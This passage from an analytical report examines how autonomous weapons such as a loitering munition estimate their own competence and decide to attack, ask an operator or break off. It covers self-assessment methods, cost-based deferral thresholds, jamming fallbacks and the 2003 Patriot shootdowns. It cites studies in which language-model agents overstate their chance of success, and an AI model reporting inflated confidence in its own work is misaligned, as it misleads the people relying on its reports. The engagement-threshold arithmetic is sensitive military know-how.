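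MindfuL's score relies on past performance in similar scenes. A system that plans a whole mission can also simulate its plan repeatedly and count how often the plan succeeds. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. The method applies most directly to a system that plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step.

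The method separates five factors. For the munition, they would be:

- **User intent:** whether the software translated the commander's order into the right task
- **Model validity:** whether its model of the world matches the world
- **Solver quality:** whether the planning software found a good plan with the computing time it had
- **Expected outcomes:** how good the likely results of that plan are
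- **Past experience:** how similar missions went

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed formulas for two factors, solver quality and expected outcomes. They discuss possible approaches to the other three, which they consider harder to quantify.

To assess outcomes, the system runs its plan many times in simulation, with chance events, and gives each run a score. An evaluator sets the lowest acceptable score. The system then calculates G, the average amount by which runs exceed that standard, and L, the average amount by which they fall short, counting zero for runs on the other side. In its simplest form, the confidence indicator is

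I = (G − L) / (G + L)

The indicator, I, ranges from −1 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, a run is equally likely to score 25 or −5, and the standard is 0. G is 12.5, L is 2.5, and I is 10/15, or about 0.67. This value suggests fairly high confidence even though the plan fails half the time, because the indicator weighs the size of gains and losses as well as how often they occur.

For a weapon, the choice of scores is therefore decisive. Suppose that 90 percent of the munition's simulated attacks hit an armored vehicle, which earns 10 points, and 10 percent hit a harvester. If hitting a harvester loses 10 points, I is 0.8. If it loses 100, I drops to −0.05, although the munition and the odds are the same. An official who is shown a value of 0.8 learns little from it unless the developer also discloses the penalty for hitting a harvester. The method also allows a separate indicator for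 each kind of outcome. This would suit a weapon better, because a high chance of destroying armored vehicles couldn't then offset the risk to farmers.

The study's main example is a delivery truck that must reach its destination before a motorcycle gang catches it. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road map, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the indicator was negative. The truck was following the best possible plan for its model, so the difficulty came from the map and starting positions. In another case, the indicator fell to −1 on a map with several escape routes because the planning software had not finished computing a plan. More computing time might have helped in that case, but not in the first.

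Solver quality is meant to distinguish such cases by comparing the simulated results of the system's planner with those of a planner the developer trusts. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead performed about as well as the trusted one. On a network of 45 intersections, those that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 steps ahead. A munition whose planner worked well in a small search area could likewise perform poorly in a larger one, even if its camera and recognition model were perfect.

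### Reassessing during the mission

An estimate made before launch goes out of date when conditions change. Repeating all the simulations every second would be too slow, so *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) proposes repeating them only when something unexpected happens. The robot saves its predictions from the first simulations and compares them with what it observes as it moves.

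The comparison uses a surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. Suppose the munition's model predicts that it will fly 300 meters in ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 10 meters, but a headwind slows it and it flies only 278. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a deviation at least that large in either direction is about 0.03. If the designer set the threshold at 0.05, the munition runs new simulations from its current position and reports a new confidence score.

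Even a perfectly accurate model would fall below 0.05 on about one check in twenty, so a munition that checked every second would soon trigger unnecessary simulations. A lower threshold reduces these false alarms but may delay or prevent detection of a real change.

In the 2023 experiments, a simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and dust. It made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles moved during the run, the robot completed significantly more deliveries if it reassessed its chances along the way than if it assessed them only at the start. Reassessing made no difference when the obstacles did not move.

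*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) added tests with a real wheeled robot that had to drive a few meters across a laboratory floor. The table shows the average surprise index over 20 runs per condition, where 1 means observations matched the predictions and 0 means complete surprise.

| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
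| Disturbance that the model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| The same disturbance, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path blocked by an unexpected obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The real disturbance, a patch of sandbags, produced a weaker signal than the simulated one, so a threshold that works in simulation may need adjusting on a real robot. In ten further demonstrations, a researcher supervised the robot. When a box blocked the path, the robot stopped and reported "very bad confidence". The researcher steered it around the box, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip.

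Each surprise check took about three milliseconds, but each new assessment took 46 seconds because the robot ran ten detailed simulations. The robot could wait in place for the result, but a munition flying at 30 meters per second would cover nearly 1.4 kilometers in that time, and a twenty-second dive would be over before the result arrived. Faster computers and simpler simulations would shorten the delay, though simpler simulations may be less accurate. For now, this approach looks more useful for deciding whether to continue a search than for stopping a dive.

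### When the world model is wrong

All these simulations share a weakness because the system tests its plan against the same picture of the world that it used to make the plan. If the recognition model has labeled a harvester as an armored vehicle, every simulated attack will be an attack on an armored vehicle. Ten thousand runs would then give a very precise estimate of the chance of a successful attack on an armored vehicle, when the actual target is a harvester.

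Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind the indicators come largely from "the agent's own rendition of the task" and may be untrustworthy from the start, so they call for checking predictions against actual results, for instance with the Brier score.

The surprise index offers some protection because it compares the model with real observations, but it covers only the quantities that the designer chose to track. Conlon and colleagues tracked position in the robot tests, and nearby craters and dust in the earlier ones. If a munition tracked only its own position, the index would not flag a harvester standing where the model predicted a tank. If the model also predicted the vehicle's length on radar, or its appearance from another angle, the index might flag the harvester.

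The published tests also simplify the world model's task in two other ways. In the 2023 experiments, the model used the same rules of motion as the simulator and lacked only the obstacles that the robot had not yet seen. In the laboratory, the researchers put printed markers on the obstacles so that the robot could identify them reliably. Both choices make sense in a study of when to reassess, but they remove the problem that the munition has over the snow.

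Learning the world model from recorded runs doesn't solve this. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained neural networks to forecast a simulated system's entire run and calculate the probability of each outcome. With this method, engineers don't have to write the simulator by hand, but a model trained only on summer flights may forecast winter ones badly.

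*Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second assessment that estimates whether the robot's first prediction of success is correct. This could catch mistakes that follow a pattern, such as a robot regularly overestimating its chance of success in narrow corridors. But the second assessment also has limits, and an enemy's new decoy may fall outside the limits of both. At some point the evidence has to come from outside the system, for instance from trials with known results.

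### Whether language models know when to abstain

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, are moving into military planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI to use AI agents in operational planning. Researchers have also used language models to plan the actions of robots. A user can ask such a model whether a plan will work and get an answer with a level of confidence expressed in plain words.

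The best recent measurements come from programming, where tests show whether the work succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
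|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates separated good solutions from bad ones only slightly better than chance. Newer models have replaced them, so the exact figures are out of date.

The reviewer confidently predicted success on 72 percent of failed tasks, but on only 45 percent when told to look for bugs. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell about equally for good and bad solutions, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates produced much better calibration. That correction could bring average confidence in line with the actual success rate without helping anyone decide which solution to reject.

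Comparing forecasts from several models didn't work well either. Before any work began, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared forecasts were right. A planning staff that took agreement between models as confirmation would usually have been misled.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models would decline work they were likely to fail. A model could accept or refuse each of nine programming contracts, earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately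 rational given their own estimates of success, so the losses came mainly from errors in those estimates, which a better rule for when to abstain would not have fixed.

Making progress on a task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates of their chance of success. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models in the study became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

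Questions that have no good answer test abstention more directly. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Larger models were little better at abstaining, and further training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average. A planning model may have the same problem when an order does not specify which of two bridges the commander means.

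*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) combines a language model with conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in a microwave and the table holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the set of plausible actions includes using either bowl, so the robot asks which to use. The method can guarantee a chosen success rate, but only if the tasks used for calibration resemble the ones the robot will face.

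Evidence on vision-language models, which process images as well as text, is more relevant to the munition. Whitehead and colleagues found in 2022 that models relying on their own confidence had to refuse more than nine in ten questions about photographs to keep errors to 1 percent of their answers. Current models are much more accurate and would probably refuse fewer, but an army would still need to know the refusal rate for its own sensors and targets.

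Training can improve a model's estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) describes rewarding a language model when its stated confidence matched the eventual result. In a text-based household simulation, this made the model's confidence a usable early warning of failure without reducing its success rate. The experiments used fairly small models, and the results on a simulated shopping site were inconclusive.

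The improvement was mostly in predicting which tasks the model would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail. The equivalent for the munition would be learning that snowy farmland is difficult, but not which of the vehicles below is a harvester. A commander could use such a warning to decide not to launch the munition in January. The training also requires many attempts with known outcomes, which a single-use weapon rarely provides.

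## The rule for engaging, asking or stopping

The munition needs a rule for deciding, based on an estimate such as 0.95, whether to attack, ask the operator or break off. The standard rule compares how bad a mistake would be with how bad holding back would be.

### Weighing a mistake against a deferral

Let p be the probability that an identification is right, L the cost of attacking the wrong object and d the cost of deferring. An attack then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and the munition should defer when

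(1 − p) × L > d, or equivalently p < 1 − d/L

Suppose a wrong attack counts as a loss of 100 and a deferral as a loss of 2, which covers the delay and the operator's time. The munition should then attack only when p is above 98 percent. The expected loss from attacking is 5 when p is 95 percent, which is worse than deferring, and 1 when p is 99 percent, which is better.

The threshold depends only on how many deferrals the commander considers as bad as one wrong attack. In this example, that number is 50. If it were 1,000 for a wrong attack near a village, the threshold would rise to 99.9 percent.

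The idea dates from 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021). The munition only has to determine which side of the threshold p is on, which is less demanding than estimating p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that a more exact probability on the same side would not change the decision.

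But a calibration error does a lot of harm when it moves the model's stated confidence across the threshold. Suppose the model gives 99 percent confidence for 1,000 identifications, but only 90 percent of them are right. The developer expects 10 wrong attacks, with a total penalty of 1,000. The munition makes 100, with a total penalty of 10,000. Asking every time would have led to a penalty of only 2,000, so with a badly calibrated model the rule does worse than always asking. Raising the threshold to 99.5 percent helps only if identifications above the new threshold are more accurate.

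People have to set the penalty scores. An army that set the score for deferring at 40 would allow attacks at just over 60 percent confidence. But the legal duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones is just as strict when deferring is inconvenient, so a weapon also needs a minimum confidence level that no choice of scores can lower.

### Error against coverage

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. A lower threshold increases coverage, the share of cases the model answers, but usually leads to more errors. The table shows the results of three thresholds for the hypothetical model whose confidence was accurate in summer and too high in snow.

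| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Accepted answers wrong in summer | Accepted answers wrong in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 10.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 16.5% | 38.0% |

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes how engineers draw this as a curve, by moving the threshold from 0 to 1 and plotting error against coverage at each step. In summer, deferring on half the cases cuts the munition's error rate by more than two-thirds. In snow, the curve is nearly flat, and the munition could defer on half the cases and still be wrong on 30 percent of the rest.

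A commander can set a maximum error rate, and the developer then chooses the lowest threshold that meets it, which gives the most coverage. The developer should measure errors on pictures not used in training and allow for chance. *SIFT* (2026) allows for chance with a 2017 method that compares the maximum with an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. If a model makes no mistakes in 50 accepted identifications, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 2 percent, the developer would need 149 accepted identifications without a mistake, and more after trying several thresholds on the same pictures.

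A limit on the average error is also weaker than the cost rule. If nine-tenths of the accepted identifications have a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the rest have a 10 percent chance, the average is 1.9 percent. The munition meets a 2 percent limit but makes some attacks that it would have deferred under the cost rule.

A threshold can also stop working when the mix of cases changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, including some it can't handle. When those rose to 30 percent of all requests, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75 percent. Correcting for the exact new mix restored that share to 93.5 percent, but coverage dropped to 45.5 percent.

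The system did worse when the requests looked the same but the right answers changed, which is roughly the problem a good decoy creates for the munition. After a moderate change, recalibrating with new labeled examples restored most of the accuracy but cut coverage by about half. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated system stopped answering. That may well be the right result, but recalibration requires new labels, which can't be collected while a munition is in flight.

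### When the operator may be wrong too

So far, the penalty for asking has been set on the assumption that the operator always answers correctly. A method called learning to defer does not make that assumption. Developers train the system on examples that record both the correct label and a person's answer, so that it learns which cases people handle better than it does. It can then defer when a person is likely to help, rather than whenever its own confidence is low.

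In this invented example, a wrong attack again has a loss of 100, asking has a loss of 2 plus the expected loss from the operator's errors, and breaking off has a loss of 8. For simplicity, every operator error leads to a wrong attack.

| Conditions | Model right | Operator right | Cost of attacking | Cost of asking | Cost of breaking off | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear summer day | 99% | 97% | 1 | 5 | 8 | Attack |
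| Snow, good video | 70% | 96% | 30 | 6 | 8 | Ask |
| Thick smoke | 60% | 80% | 40 | 22 | 8 | Break off |

A rule based only on the model's confidence would send both the snow and the smoke cases to the operator. Learning to defer shows that the operator can't see much through smoke either.

The rule also lets the munition attack by itself at lower confidence when its operator is less reliable, because operator errors raise the expected loss from asking. With a perfect operator, the threshold is 98 percent. If the operator is wrong 5 percent of the time, the expected loss from asking is 7 and the threshold falls to 93 percent. A designer who doesn't want weapons to attack at lower confidence when crews are tired needs the fixed minimum here as well.

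The training data are the practical obstacle. The system needs records of operators judging the kinds of scenes it will encounter, and operators' reliability changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this change in reliability.

### Fifty false alarms for ten real ones

A confidence threshold mostly catches ambiguous cases, such as a vehicle half hidden by trees. Hendrickx and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, in which a model withholds its answer because the input is unlike its training data. The munition needs both, so it would also defer when its novelty detector flags the input.

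Suppose the munition encounters 1,000 objects, of which 1 percent are unfamiliar. Its detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar objects, but also 5 percent of familiar ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 unfamiliar objects and about 50 of the 990 familiar ones, so only about one alarm in six is for an unfamiliar object.

Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar object would barely change this, because the false alarms come from familiar ones. The false alarm rate would have to fall below 1 percent for half of the alarms to be real, and the stricter threshold this requires would miss more unfamiliar objects. In a place where 30 percent of the objects were unfamiliar, the original detector would raise 285 real alarms and 35 false ones, so nearly nine in ten would be real.

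One operator may supervise many munitions. If 20 munitions each encounter 50 objects in a forty-minute flight, the operator gets 59 alarms, or one about every 41 seconds. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewing them takes almost 30 of the 40 minutes. With 30 munitions, it takes 44 minutes, so the operator can't finish before the flight ends, even without a break. The operator also learns that most alarms are false, and so is poorly prepared for the real ones.

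Designers can cut the load by consulting the detector only when the model's answer is "target" and by grouping alarms with a common cause. One message that the ground has turned white is easier to handle than 50 questions about vehicles.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the backlog in its rule for when a language model should send a question to human experts. The model defers when the expected penalty for its own error exceeds the penalty for adding one more question to the queue. The penalty for adding a question includes the delay to later questions, so it changes with the length of the queue. For the munition, if a backlog raised the penalty for asking from 2 to 10, the threshold would drop from 98 to 90 percent. When the queue is full, the language model can't defer and gives its own answer, however doubtful.

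That may be acceptable for a customer help desk, but a weapon would then attack because its operator was busy, and an enemy could cause this by deploying enough decoys to fill the queue. A full queue should trigger the munition's fallback instead.

Saketos and colleagues also address a problem in learning from deferrals. Their system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case early on, it stops deferring those cases and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. They therefore use a low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in, so the system defers more at the start. In a munition's first winter, an army could similarly send every proposed attack to an operator until it had enough results to relax the rule.

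### When nobody can answer

A weapon cannot ask its operator for a decision when jamming has cut the link. In the war in Ukraine, a common solution is for a person to choose the target first. Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026) that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognized objects and steered the last stretch. An analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment said in Babych's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukrainian drones can finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut the link. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reports that Russian drones and missiles can likewise lock on to targets and keep guiding themselves after losing contact with their operator.

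An operator who picks the target before the link fails has in effect already decided whether to engage it. The remaining risk is a change in the last seconds, for example if the tracker jumps from a military truck to the tractor beside it.

Syzov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, relays a developer's account of a Ukrainian experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones entered an assigned area, lost contact with their operator, then searched for targets and attacked on their own. The developers said they later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. The account shows that such attacks are possible, but it gives no error rate because it omits how many objects the drones passed over or misidentified. Ukraine has not widely adopted the method.

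On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and others and found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like a gas station, where it picks its own final target, for instance propane tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that this drone hit a wall on the way and that the debris killed the three civilians.

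If designers build a drone without an antenna, it can't ask a human operator for guidance during flight. Any caution then has to come from the choice of where to use it and from a fallback that works without an operator. Cost is a weak excuse for omitting that fallback, since the computers cost only a few hundred dollars and a basic confidence check adds almost no computation.

In 2012 the US Department of Defense required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive dropped this clause. The rules on autonomous modes preserve much of its effect, but developers no longer have an explicit rule for lost communications to design to.

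Under the cost rule, the munition needs less confidence to attack when the link fails, which is also when nobody can correct it. With a perfect operator available, asking costs 2 and the munition attacks only above 98 percent confidence. Without an operator, the alternative to attacking is to break off, at a cost of 8, so the threshold falls to 92 percent. The arithmetic is sound, since giving up a mission is worse than asking a question, but few commanders would want an enemy to be able to lower the threshold by jamming the link. A simple safeguard is to keep the threshold for the working link when the link fails, and to break off in every case that would have gone to the operator.

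### Breaking off, waiting, returning and disarming

What a weapon should do next depends on how long it can wait and what happens to its warhead. Armed forces rarely publish their weapons' fallback settings, so this comparison is based on the general characteristics of each type.

| Fallback | Air-defense missile | Loitering munition | Sea drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break off | The incoming missile may get through | The target may escape | The target may escape |
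| Wait | Impossible | Minutes, until the battery runs low | Often hours, but the enemy may find it |
| Return | Impossible | Needs navigation; may endanger the launch crew | Must pass its own side's defenses |
| Disarm | Usually by self-destruction; debris falls | A heavy object falls, and the enemy may recover it | The enemy may capture it, or it drifts into shipping |

An air-defense missile and its target closing at 1,500 meters per second cover 15 kilometers in ten seconds. An operator can hardly answer a question in that time, so the crew has to settle most of its doubts before launch. After launch, the only useful fallback is to destroy the interceptor in the air. That protects an airliner that the system has mistaken for a missile, but if the threat is real, it leaves the ship or city below exposed.

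The loitering munition can wait for a jammed link to come back, which may happen once the munition has moved, but it must keep enough battery for the next step. If the disposal site is eight minutes away, it must stop waiting at least eight minutes before its battery runs out.

Returning is often the riskiest choice for the munition's own side, because the aircraft carries an explosive toward the people who launched it and an enemy who follows it finds them. Jamming that cuts the radio link may also cut the satellite navigation the munition needs to get back. It can navigate by camera instead. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia's Geran attack drones can navigate with stored images of the terrain, and Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored ones in the 1980s. But if the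 stored images show summer fields, the snow that confuses the recognition model can also make it harder for the munition to find its way home.

A sea drone has the most freedom, because it can stop its engine and float while it tries to restore contact. But an armed boat adrift is a danger to passing ships. To limit a similar danger, the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. Lawyers may disagree over whether either rule covers an armed sea drone, but a sensible default near shipping lanes would be to wait an hour and then disarm or sink the drone.

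These fallbacks work best in sequence. The munition could loiter for five minutes and try to reach the operator, then fly to the disposal site and disarm. Before launch, its designers have to decide the sequence and what interrupts it. If the link comes back, for instance, the operator should have to give new approval for any attack, since the vehicles may have moved.

### An enemy who sets out to confuse

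Military critics raise the serious objection that if a weapon stops when it can't interpret what it detects, an enemy can stop it by making targets look unfamiliar. Smoke, odd paint or a sheet of reflective plastic on each roof may cost far less than the munitions they turn away. Unlike decoys, which have to resemble real vehicles, these measures only have to look strange enough to trigger a deferral.

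The research supports part of this. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) shows that altered inputs can seriously degrade systems that choose between a model and an expert. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that a classifier that may abstain faces a trade-off between ordinary performance and resistance to attack. A better algorithm for deciding when to abstain can improve this trade-off but cannot eliminate it.

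A munition that always defers is useless, and test standards can rule it out. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) treats the risk of a system that accepts no cases as infinite, so a system can't earn a certificate by refusing everything. Testers could similarly require a munition to accept a minimum share of cases while an opposing team tries to make it defer. This would fit the US directive, which does not require weapons to reduce risk by never engaging.

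But an enemy who can make a munition hesitate may also be able to make one that never defers attack a harvester, a decoy or a friendly vehicle. Laidlaw (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, notes that in many safety-critical uses, abstaining on a manipulated input does less harm than giving a wrong answer. This is usually true for the munition, since it may get another chance if it breaks off with battery to spare, but not if it dives at plastic sheeting.

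Commanders can also set different thresholds for different missions. Suppose a warship in empty water faces a fast, low object. If wasting an interceptor counts as a loss of 20 and holding fire as a loss of 15, the crew should shoot when the probability that the object is a threat exceeds 25 percent. Under an airline route, a wrong shot might count as a loss of 10,000, which raises the threshold to 99.85 percent. An enemy would find the first system hard to paralyze and the second much easier, but paralysis is worth accepting under an airline route. The commander should fix the thresholds before the mission, because if the crew lowers them under pressure, the enemy gets the mistaken attack that confusing the system did not produce by itself.

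*When Not to Classify* (2017) treats anomalous inputs as possible signs of an attack on the classifier. One anomalous image over farmland means little, but a cluster of them around a single road may mean that somebody is hiding something there. Suppose the enemy interferes with 5 percent of flights, and such clusters appear on 80 percent of those flights and 2 percent of the others. The chance that the enemy interfered with a flight that shows a cluster is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.019), or about 68 percent.

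That is a good reason to report the location, switch to another sensor or send a reconnaissance drone, but not to attack, because a hidden column and a farmer's new greenhouses can produce the same alarms. The 2 percent figure also comes from familiar terrain. After the first snowfall, clusters of alarms would appear on nearly every flight and reveal almost nothing about the enemy.

The objection still largely applies where holding back has very serious consequences within seconds, as it does for the warship. Stopping has far less serious consequences for a munition that can circle over farmland for another twenty minutes.

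## Whether the operator can take over the decision

The earlier calculation assumed that an operator took 30 seconds to respond and judged 96 percent of the snow scenes correctly. The case for deferral depends on these invented figures, because passing a decision to a person helps only if the person decides better than the machine would have, and in the time left.

### From question to answer

Suppose the munition over the snow labels a vehicle "target" with a confidence of 0.71, below its threshold, and sends a query while the operator is watching video from another munition. The operator then has to notice the query, understand it, decide and act. The times below are invented.

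| Step | What the operator needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A working link, and a signal that stands out from the rest of the console | 4 seconds |
| Understand | The picture, the location and the reason for the question | 15 seconds |
| Decide | Knowledge the munition lacks, and the authority to refuse | 8 seconds |
| Act | A control that does what the operator expects, and a munition that can still respond | 3 seconds |

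Understanding takes longest because the operator starts without context. The operator can't tell from the figure 0.71 whether trees are hiding the vehicle or the ground is unfamiliar, and those problems call for different checks.

The munition has to send the question before it starts its 20-second dive, because the answer takes 30 seconds and would otherwise arrive at least ten seconds after impact. Circling for those 30 seconds has little drawback.

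In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton timed 26 people taking back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest drivers in both conditions took more than 20 seconds, longer than the ten seconds that the UN's lane-keeping rule guarantees in normal circumstances.

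Shorter warnings also produce worse driving. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took over faster if they had practiced a takeover before, and if the alert used sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took over more slowly.

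These times probably underestimate how long a weapon's operator would need. Researchers often measure only until the driver touches the wheel or a pedal, which may happen before the driver fully understands the situation. A driver who looks up also sees a familiar kind of road, whereas the munition's operator has to interpret an overhead picture of something that was difficult for the recognition model to identify.

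### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defense system that uses radar to track aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

#### The Tornado

The British Tornado mentioned earlier was descending toward its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded challenge to which an aircraft should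 reply in code, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

The battery's crew lacked nearly everything that could have corrected the classification. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew didn't know because some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send an encrypted IFF challenge, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery.

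The British board of inquiry also criticized the Army's training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system but gave them little practice in identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

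#### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. Published accounts differ on the cause.

*Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) draws on Central Command's summary of the incident. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command center ordered a launch.

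*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a false track caused by radar interference. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to examine the shootdowns. In his account, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby so that people could take a second look. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

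Neither account gives the time the crews had. If Hawley's is right, the Army had already put a person between the classification and the launch, and that safeguard failed because the officer's order had an effect he did not intend. More time to study the track might not have corrected that misunderstanding.

#### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the board attributed the friendly-fire incidents, which also included a US aircraft firing on a Patriot battery, to three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, air defense units shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the conditions. The Army had trained operators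 to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the war had about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, nearly a fifth, were mistaken. Even an accurate classifier could produce that share. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and two fatal mistakes in two million observations would be an error rate of one in a million.

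The board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley agreed that crews needed better training but doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system at all. A general had asked his laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which Hawley considered an unrealistic demand. When a machine does most of the work, people notice problems late and must then rebuild their understanding of the situation before they can intervene.

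### Would competence-boundary awareness have helped?

The Tornado met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so rechecking the track against them would have changed nothing. Checking the battery's own equipment might have helped more. Software can detect missing IFF codes and a missing data link, then warn the crew that an aircraft's failure to reply is weak evidence that it is hostile.

Suppose that 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer and that enemy missiles never do. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the track is a missile by 100. If we take the board's 4,000 to 1 as rough starting odds in favor of a friendly aircraft, the track is still 40 times more likely to be friendly. If faults and missing codes raise the failure rate to 10 percent, it is 400 times more likely. The flight path would have to be very strong evidence of a missile to reverse those odds.

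Such a warning would still have left the crew less than a minute. A short automatic hold followed by a second classification might have been more useful, since the Tornado's path was about to change. But the crew believed a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, holding fire would have been dangerous.

In the F/A-18 case, a monitor would have needed to detect the interference. Agreement between two batteries was poor confirmation if both were making the same kind of error. The officer at headquarters also needed a display that clearly showed which mode the batteries were in, which is a simpler requirement than having a system estimate its own competence.

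### A later case: the USS *Gettysburg*

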